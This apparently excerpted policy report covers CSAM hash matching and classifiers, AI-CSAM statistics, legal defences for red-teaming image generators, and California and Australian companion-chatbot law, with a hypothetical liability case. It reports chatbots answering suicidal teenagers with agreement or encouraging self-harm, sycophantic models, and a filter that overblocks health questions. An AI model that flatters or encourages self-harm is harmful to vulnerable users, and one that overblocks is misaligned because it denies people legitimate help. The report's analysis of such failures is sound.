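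The fingerprint has to still match after small changes to the picture, such as resizing or compression. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, converts the picture to shades of grey at a standard size and divides it into a grid. It then measures how the brightness changes in each part of the grid and records the results as a list of 144 numbers.

In a simplified example, fingerprints have only eight digits and the list contains 10110010. A resized copy of the listed picture might produce 10110011, which differs in one place, so the software would report a match. A new picture might produce 01011100, which differs in six places, so the software would let it through. Meta's free tool, PDQ, works in much the same way but uses 256 digits.

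A new picture doesn't match any fingerprint on the list, even if it shows the same kind of abuse, because a fingerprint describes the arrangement of light and dark, not the subject. A nudified photograph of a classmate goes undetected for the same reason. If an analyst later confirms that an AI-generated picture is illegal, its fingerprint can go on the list and the software will recognise copies of it.

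The British government acknowledges this limit in its factsheet on a new law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Border officers can scan a phone in about 15 seconds for anything in the police's Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of files, but the scan finds nothing if the phone contains only new material.

### Who supplies the lists and tools

NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports from companies and the public, and it shares fingerprints (hashes) of confirmed images with companies. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) does similar work in Britain, and its analysts also search for abuse images themselves. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA, which Character.AI uses, and Cloudflare offers a scanning tool to websites that use its network. Thorn, an American non-profit, sells a product that combines hash matching with a classifier for new images.

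Victims can add to the lists too. In Britain, children can send a picture of themselves to Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, 420 reports in the first half of 2026 concerned pictures that children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

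More companies will soon have to use these lists. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom finalised rules that extend hash matching to pornography sites. The government's announcement, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), points out that a platform can remove a match without anyone looking at it. That spares moderators, but it also means a wrong entry on a shared list could cause the same mistake on every service that uses it.

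### Classifiers for pictures nobody has seen

Ofcom's rules also require large platforms to look for CSAM that is not on any list, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). The duty covers only publicly shared content and will start in February 2027 if Parliament approves. To meet it, a platform needs a classifier that analyses what a picture shows.

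Engineers usually train a classifier on thousands of examples, but possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime. One solution is to train the classifier on the computers of an organisation that may lawfully hold the images, such as a police force. The images stay there, and the engineers take away only the trained model. Thorn says it trained its classifier partly on material from NCMEC's CyberTipline.

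A developer can also combine two classifiers that can be trained without abuse images, one for sexual content and one for age. This is easier to build but unreliable for teenagers, because even the best age-estimation programs can be wrong by a few years.

Published error rates are scarce. Farid has estimated that PhotoDNA makes about one false match in 50 billion comparisons, which is credible for a tool that looks only for copies of known images. For new images, a 2022 European Commission impact assessment reported that Thorn's classifier could be set so that 99.9% of its flags were correct and it found 80% of the abuse images in a test set.

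As with crisis detectors, precision will fall when abuse images are rarer than they were in the test. If half of Thorn's test pictures were abuse images, the classifier must have wrongly flagged about 0.08% of the others. If a platform then used it on 100 million uploads, 1,000 of them abuse images, it would catch 800 of those and wrongly flag about 80,000 innocent pictures, so only 1% of its flags would be correct. This estimate could be too high or too low, depending on the true proportion of abuse images in the test set.

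Neither figure is specific to AI-generated images, for which there appear to be no published error rates. Outside researchers can hardly measure them, because they can't lawfully assemble a test set.

### False accusations and private pictures

A false alarm about CSAM can do lasting damage to an innocent person. The New York Times reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's groin because a doctor needed to see a swelling. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

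No list could have contained those photographs, so a classifier flagged them by mistake, and human reviewers didn't correct it. Police also receive many mistaken referrals. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that of 4,192 referrals that Irish police received through NCMEC in 2020, about 20% contained actual CSAM and about 11% were false alarms. Much of the remainder was material that the police couldn't act on or classify as illegal, so the share of unproductive referrals was higher than 11%.

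Ofcom's new rules make false detections more serious, because platforms will have to permanently ban adults who share CSAM. Martin reports exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report an unsolicited picture. A parent wrongly flagged over a medical photograph of their child would also need a working appeals process.

The other objection is that finding new CSAM in private messages would require software to examine everyone's family pictures and a person to look at whatever it flagged. Ofcom has avoided the hardest part of this problem by limiting the duty to public content, and it says it has no power to make companies scan people's devices. For encrypted chats, platforms may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that the police have identified. Ofcom accepts that even this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". The compromise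 is reasonable while error rates remain unknown, but it leaves new images in private chats largely undetected.

### What the published totals count

The IWF's figures for AI-generated CSAM in 2025 show rises of 14%, 154% and 26,385%, depending on what it counted.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 | 14% |
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | 154% |
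| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | 26,385% |

The top row comes from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) and the second from its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The government's factsheet gives the video figures, except for the 13, which has to be calculated from the percentage. The percentage rise is so large because the starting number is so small. If the 8,029 includes the videos, the number of still pictures fell by about a third, which suggests that offenders were moving to video as the generators improved.

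One report can contain many images. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* adds that some creators make large sets showing the same child, so the number of images isn't the number of children. The 491 reports are a small part of the 311,610 that the IWF confirmed in 2025 as containing or linking to CSAM. Some of the AI material was on companion chatbot sites.

NCMEC's totals are far larger because they count incoming reports, whereas the IWF counts material that its analysts have assessed. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gave 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, which contained no information that anyone could act on. By August 2026 NCMEC had changed the 2025 total to "more than 400,000" and no longer mentioned Amazon. With the new total, reports rose about sixfold from 2024 to 2025,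 instead of more than twentyfold.

Few of the 400,000 reports describe someone making CSAM with AI:

| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI involved, but too little information to say how | more than 200,000 |
| User gave an AI tool an abuse file without a written prompt | more than 145,000 |
| User uploaded a file and wrote a prompt to try to generate CSAM | more than 30,000 |
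| Company found CSAM in training data | more than 12,000 |
| User generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |

Many of the 145,000 reports probably involved old images that hash matching recognised at upload. They show that offenders are uploading abuse images to AI tools, but not that the tools generated new ones. The 7,000 reports of generated material are less than 2% of the total, but this may be an undercount because companies can report only what they detect.

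Reporting practices can also lower the totals. Fight the New Drug, an anti-pornography campaign group, notes that the total number of CyberTipline reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies could now bundle reports about the same viral content. The total for 2025 was 21.3 million, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), so AI-related reports made up about 2% of all reports without Amazon's and 7% with them.

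Police also need to know whether a picture is AI-generated, because a real photograph may show a child who needs rescuing. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the reporting companies labelled about 11,000. NCMEC takes this as evidence that companies identify too few AI-generated files. That is probably right, because the reporting form has had a box for AI-generated material since October 2023, but NCMEC gives no error rate for its own labels.

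### Why developers can't simply test for it

The obvious way to test an image generator's safeguards is to ask it for CSAM, but if the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image. The British government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies that try this are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk", so they can't find out when a safeguard fails or whether a repair has worked. Leaving a model untested is also risky. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Wölfel, Valerius and Herbold, 2026) warns that developers, researchers and company representatives may face criminal liability for what users make.

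In Britain, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to offences involving CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers can set conditions, make breaching them a crime punishable by a fine, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers.

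The power to make these regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026, but both Houses of Parliament must first approve the regulations, and ministers must then authorise each tester. The Act permits testing but does not require it, so developers can ignore the scheme. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

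The same Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for producing CSAM. This offence was not yet in force in August. The factsheet says it targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and won't criminalise AI developers. Making or supplying nudification tools has been a separate offence since June. A developer accused of that offence can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse, and records of authorised tests would be good evidence of this.

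In the United States, researchers and companies are still asking for similar protection. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a Stanford University proposal for a federal safe harbour that would let companies test their models without fear of prosecution. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks the states for a safe harbour for good-faith work to prevent CSAM.

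With such protection, someone could make abuse images and call it research. Britain's scheme guards against this by authorising testers in advance, which seems safer than judging their motives afterwards. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports a change in US law but expresses doubt that xAI is much interested in making Grok safer. A safe harbour would remove a careful company's reason not to test without motivating an indifferent company to start.

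A recent American ruling on AI-generated CSAM doesn't solve the problem either. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg used Stable Diffusion to make realistic sexual images of children and sent some to a minor. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), decided on 25 August, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit considered only the charge of possessing the images. It had to reconcile three Supreme Court decisions: a 1969 decision that protects possession of obscene material at home, a 1990 decision that lets states ban possession of images of real children, and a 2002 decision that rejected the government's arguments for banning virtual ones.

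A US court held that the First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child sexual abuse images if they show no real person and never leave the home, according to *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026). The judge who wrote the opinion invited the Supreme Court to reconsider its precedents. The appeal did not cover the charges of producing and distributing the images, and a company that tests a generator at its offices is producing images outside anyone's home. In Britain, possession is illegal even if the images show no real child.

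### Tests that avoid making the material

Developers can test a prompt filter without generating CSAM by disconnecting the image generator, sending forbidden requests to the filter and counting how many it blocks. This doesn't show what the model would generate if a request got through.

They can also compare the training pictures with hash lists, which finds known abuse images but misses new ones. They can test separately whether the model can draw children in innocent scenes and adults in sexual ones. If it can do both, it may be able to combine them, so the cautious course is to remove one ability. For a general image generator, that usually means removing pornography from the training data, since many users have good reasons to ask for pictures of children.

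Finally, testers can test the safeguards with lawful substitutes, such as requests for sexualised pictures of imaginary adults. If the filter blocks these reliably, it will probably block many requests involving children. But the wording, slang and subjects differ, and a service that allows adult nudity can't use the test in this form. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, tells testers to imitate real offenders' behaviour while staying within the law. These aims conflict for CSAM because the most realistic test would be illegal.

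## California's companion chatbot law and who answers for a failed safeguard

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) has required companion chatbot operators in the state to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal content. People injured by an operator's violation can sue. A second statute, Adam's Law, adds stricter duties towards children from July 2027. Neither law regulates the companies that sell crisis detectors, so if a detector fails, existing product liability, negligence and contract law will largely determine who pays.

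### Which chatbots SB 243 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition applies however the maker markets the chatbot. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers.

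ChatGPT probably meets this definition, although it is a general assistant. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warns that a bank's financial coach or a school's study helper might meet it too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that such wide definitions burden products with little risk of emotional dependence. But a law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT.

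The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to Californians. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that this includes companies that didn't develop the chatbot.

### The protocol and the duties towards minors

An operator may let its chatbot talk to users, whatever their age, only if it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include sending users who express suicidal thoughts a message that refers them to a crisis service. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

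The law sets no limit on how many users in crisis a protocol may miss, and it doesn't specify whether a vague remark counts as expressing suicidal thoughts. A pop-up triggered by certain phrases, like the one Character.AI introduced in 2024, might therefore be enough to comply.

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. An operator that accepts any birthdate a user types may know of few minors, and because these duties depend on what it knows, it has little reason to find out more.

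### What the annual report would reveal

From 1 July 2027, each operator must report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for responding to suicidal users and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with them.

This would expose an operator that has no referral system. Three of the four companion apps told Australia's regulator in 2025 that they had none. A sudden fall in referrals could also reveal a broken detector. But the number of referrals can't show how many users a detector missed, as two hypothetical operators illustrate.

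| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Of these, users who got a referral | 1,350 | 300 |
| Other users who got a referral | 650 | 1,700 |
| Referrals reported to the state | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Operator A's detector has a sensitivity of 90% and operator B's only 20%, but both report 2,000 referrals. The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't require them to publish error rates. Clinicians would have to check a sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many cases the detector missed.

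An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself, according to a California Legislature analysis. Comparing detections with referrals would have shown whether operators acted on what they detected, a central question in the Raine case. That version also required regular independent audits.

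### Adam's Law

James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). DLA Piper (2025) reports that Newsom thought this might amount to a ban on children's use. He was probably right, since all 18 chatbots in the SAFE-Teen tests sometimes failed.

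Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Raine, on 10 September 2026. The state Senate had passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026) had opposed an earlier draft unless legislators amended it, but OpenAI supported the final law.

The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators either to determine users' ages, mainly from a signal sent by the device or app store, or to give everyone the children's protections. By default, a child's chatbot may not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications, and it must limit the child to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romance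 and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

Under California's statute, once an operator determines that a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, it can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It need not notify a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, which would help a teenager with an abusive father. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes a stricter rule, writing that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

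The switch from SB 243 to Adam's Law seems to leave a six-month gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors, and California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July 2027. In between, neither law would require break reminders for children, though operators may well keep them.

### Australia's codes

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect in March 2026. Industry drafted them, and the regulator registered them after judging that they gave the community appropriate safeguards, according to eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* lists search engines, social media, pornography sites, app stores and games as covered by the codes, in addition to chatbots.

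A companion chatbot must either be prevented from generating sexually explicit and other age-inappropriate material or use appropriate age assurance. It must also provide crisis and mental health information. eSafety says a company that breaches a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. An operator whose detector missed one teenager might therefore pay no penalty under this rule if it fixed the fault when the regulator told it to.

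Australia's regulator began using the codes within about two months, giving a popular nudification service 14 days to strengthen its protections for children (eSafety, 2026). It can act before anyone is hurt, while SB 243 relies on lawsuits by people who have already suffered an injury. Adam's Law will narrow that difference by letting public prosecutors seek penalties.

### Federal bills, other states and the Federal Trade Commission

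Members of Congress have introduced many chatbot bills, but none appears to have become law. ITIF describes several of the main ones, and Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) covers the SAFE KIDS Act.

| Bill | Main proposal | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Mandatory age verification and a ban on AI companions for under-18s | Passed committee in April 2026 |
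| KIDS Act | A package on children's online safety that includes crisis referrals by chatbots | Passed the House in June 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental controls, with family accounts for children under 13 | Introduced in April 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Duties on child safety, privacy and parental control | Introduced in June 2026 |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Different rules for different types of chatbot, with self-reported ages | Introduced in July 2026 |

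The House and Senate disagree about how strong the rules should be. Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reports that key senators thought the House package did too little to hold technology companies accountable. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some dealing with chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

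By mid-November, senators hoped to attach a related measure to the annual defence bill that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Two senators had also proposed a ban on contract clauses that force children harmed online into private arbitration. The law professor Myriam Gilles told the senators that families gain little from new rights to sue if companies can move their cases into arbitration. SB 243 could have the same problem if a chatbot's terms of use contained such a clause.

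Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Whether California's SB 243 survived would depend on the bill's final wording.

For now, states are writing most of the new rules. *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes them as filling a vacuum left by Congress. ITIF counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. It lists Oregon, Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New York, Washington and Iowa as taking an approach to crisis referral similar to California's. Illinois and Nevada regulate the use of chatbots in therapy. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are trying to shape these laws to exempt some key products.

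The Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from users' attention. The agency used its power to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years and may lead to a public report or to enforcement, but they don't compensate anyone.

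### If a purchased detector misses a teenager

In a hypothetical case set in autumn 2027, a 15-year-old Californian uses a companion app that runs one company's model and another company's crisis detector. For several weeks he hints at suicide. The detector never flags him, the chatbot answers with affection and agreement, and he seriously injures himself. His family sues the app's operator and the two other companies on his behalf.

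Both California statutes clearly apply to the operator, but a single missed detection may not violate either of them. SB 243 requires the operator to have a protocol but doesn't require the protocol to be perfect. Under Adam's Law, the duty to notify a parent or connect the child to a crisis line starts only when the operator "determines" that there is a credible and imminent threat, and an operator whose detector flagged nothing probably made no such determination. A family suing the operator would do better to argue that the whole protocol was inadequate, or that the operator failed to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

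If they won under Adam's Law, they could recover actual damages, while SB 243 allows the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A prosecutor could separately seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of Adam's Law. That maximum is small for one boy, but it would reach $50 million if the same fault affected 10,000 children.

Under California's product liability law, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Judge Conway's ruling in Megan Garcia's case would help the family because it treated missing safeguards as possible product defects. But this app did have a detector, so the family might have to show that a better one was available, such as one that reads the whole conversation.

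A negligence claim depends on whether the operator took reasonable care. The family's lawyers would ask whether the operator had tested the detector on its own users' chats and why it had chosen that threshold. Relying only on a supplier's main test result would be careless. Mila's classifier, for example, did worse on indirect messages than its main result suggested.

The operator's best defence might be that the lack of a referral didn't cause the injury. The Koko trial found that many people don't expect to follow a referral, so it would be hard to prove that one would probably have prevented the injury. The family would have a stronger case over what the chatbot wrote. The operator couldn't defend against that claim by arguing that the AI acted on its own, because a 2025 state law removed that defence. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) lists the change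 among that autumn's new laws.

The operator might also rely on its terms of use, but California lets minors cancel most contracts they have made.

A developer that only supplies the model to a chatbot's operator probably isn't itself an operator under either statute. A company like OpenAI, which offers its own chatbot to the public, is both developer and operator.

Under product liability law, a company that supplies a sound component generally isn't responsible for a dangerous product that someone else builds with it. The family would have to show that the model was defective or that its developer helped design the app. Conway let Garcia's claims against Google proceed because they alleged that Google was closely involved. An outside host that ran a model and handled its safety checks, as Chai's did, would also find it harder to argue that it only supplied a component.

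A negligence claim might succeed if the developer knew that its model encouraged self-harm in long conversations and sold it for companion apps without a warning. The developer's contract could make the operator responsible for adding safeguards. The boy didn't sign that contract, so it wouldn't by itself stop him from suing the developer, but it could determine which company eventually pays.

Neither statute gives the detector's supplier any duties, even though its product failed first. Against a product liability claim, the supplier could argue that checking messages over the internet is a service, and strict liability traditionally covers products. A negligence claim seems more promising. American courts can hold a company liable if it agrees to provide a service that protects other people, does so carelessly and leaves them worse off, for instance because someone relied on the service.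 The boy's lawyers could argue that the operator left out other checks because it trusted the detector.

The operator would probably sue the supplier for breach of contract, but failing to detect one teenager in crisis doesn't prove a breach. If the supplier promised a sensitivity of 99%, the detector could miss one crisis in 100 and still perform as promised. Software contracts also commonly limit damages to the fees paid. If the operator paid $50,000 for the detector and owed the family $5 million, such a limit could leave the operator to pay the remaining $4.95 million.

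Courts have settled very little of this. Conway decided only that Garcia's claims could proceed, and her ruling doesn't bind other courts. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a companion chatbot is a product, whether its replies are protected speech, or whether a safeguard that works most of the time can be defective. No court appears to have ruled on whether a crisis detector's supplier can be liable. The state lawsuits against OpenAI may not resolve these questions, because they rely mainly on consumer-protection law.

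### Bans, lawsuits, audits or narrower rules

A ban on companion chatbots for minors, as in the GUARD Act, wouldn't depend on a detector correctly interpreting a frightened child's messages. That is an advantage because companions in MIRROR-Eval rarely referred suicidal users to help. Excluded teenagers could still use general assistants, which made such referrals far more often. But a ban depends on age checks, and a child who gets past them is treated as an adult. Others may move to tiny sites with no safety staff. ITIF adds that bans remove round-the-clock support and force adults to give up privacy to prove their age. The case for a ban is therefore much stronger for companions than for assistants.

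Liability spares legislators from choosing a detector or a threshold. The operator knows its product best, and having to pay for injuries gives it a reason to find faults before they cause harm. Lawsuits can also bring out evidence, such as the transcripts in Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI. However, compensation comes only after someone is hurt, and it may not come at all. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy while Kentucky's case was still unresolved. Compulsory insurance would help, but neither California law requires it.

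Independent audits could find faults before a child is hurt. Common Sense Media says in its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* that companies can't be trusted to "grade their own homework". The group and OpenAI had already proposed audits in a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). Common Cause (2026) and other groups objected that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections.

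Adam's Law requires a first audit by 2029 and another every two years. The auditor reports on the operator's policies, how it follows them and how it tested its safeguards. The law sets no performance standard, such as a minimum sensitivity, and the public gets only a high-level summary. Until 2032, the law exempts operators with annual gross revenue below $500 million. Chai, whose reported revenue is far lower, would presumably be exempt, as would one-person companion sites.

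A true standard would set pass marks on test conversations that the operator hadn't seen. Companies might then improve only what the test measured. If the standard measured only crisis recognition, Grok 4.3 would have scored well in MIRROR-Eval despite its many harmful replies. A useful audit would also have to grade the replies, and even clinicians often disagree on those grades. Similarly, the EU's nudification ban requires adequate safeguards but doesn't set an acceptable failure rate.

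ITIF warns that broad duties to prevent "harm" could make companies block useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality to avoid lawsuits. This fear is reasonable, since the rule-based filter that Lyu and colleagues built blocked or altered most replies to borderline health questions. ITIF still supports some regulation, including crisis referrals, better parental controls and an optional setting that lets a child's device tell apps that the user is underage.

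The weakness of that approach is that it relies on parents. In Australia, fewer than half of the parents whose children used companion chatbots knew about it, and parents who don't know are unlikely to adjust the settings. ITIF also opposes limits on sycophancy, citing a study in *Science* in which users preferred flattering models even when the advice was bad. But that preference is a reason to limit sycophancy when a teenager is looking for agreement that life isn't worth living.
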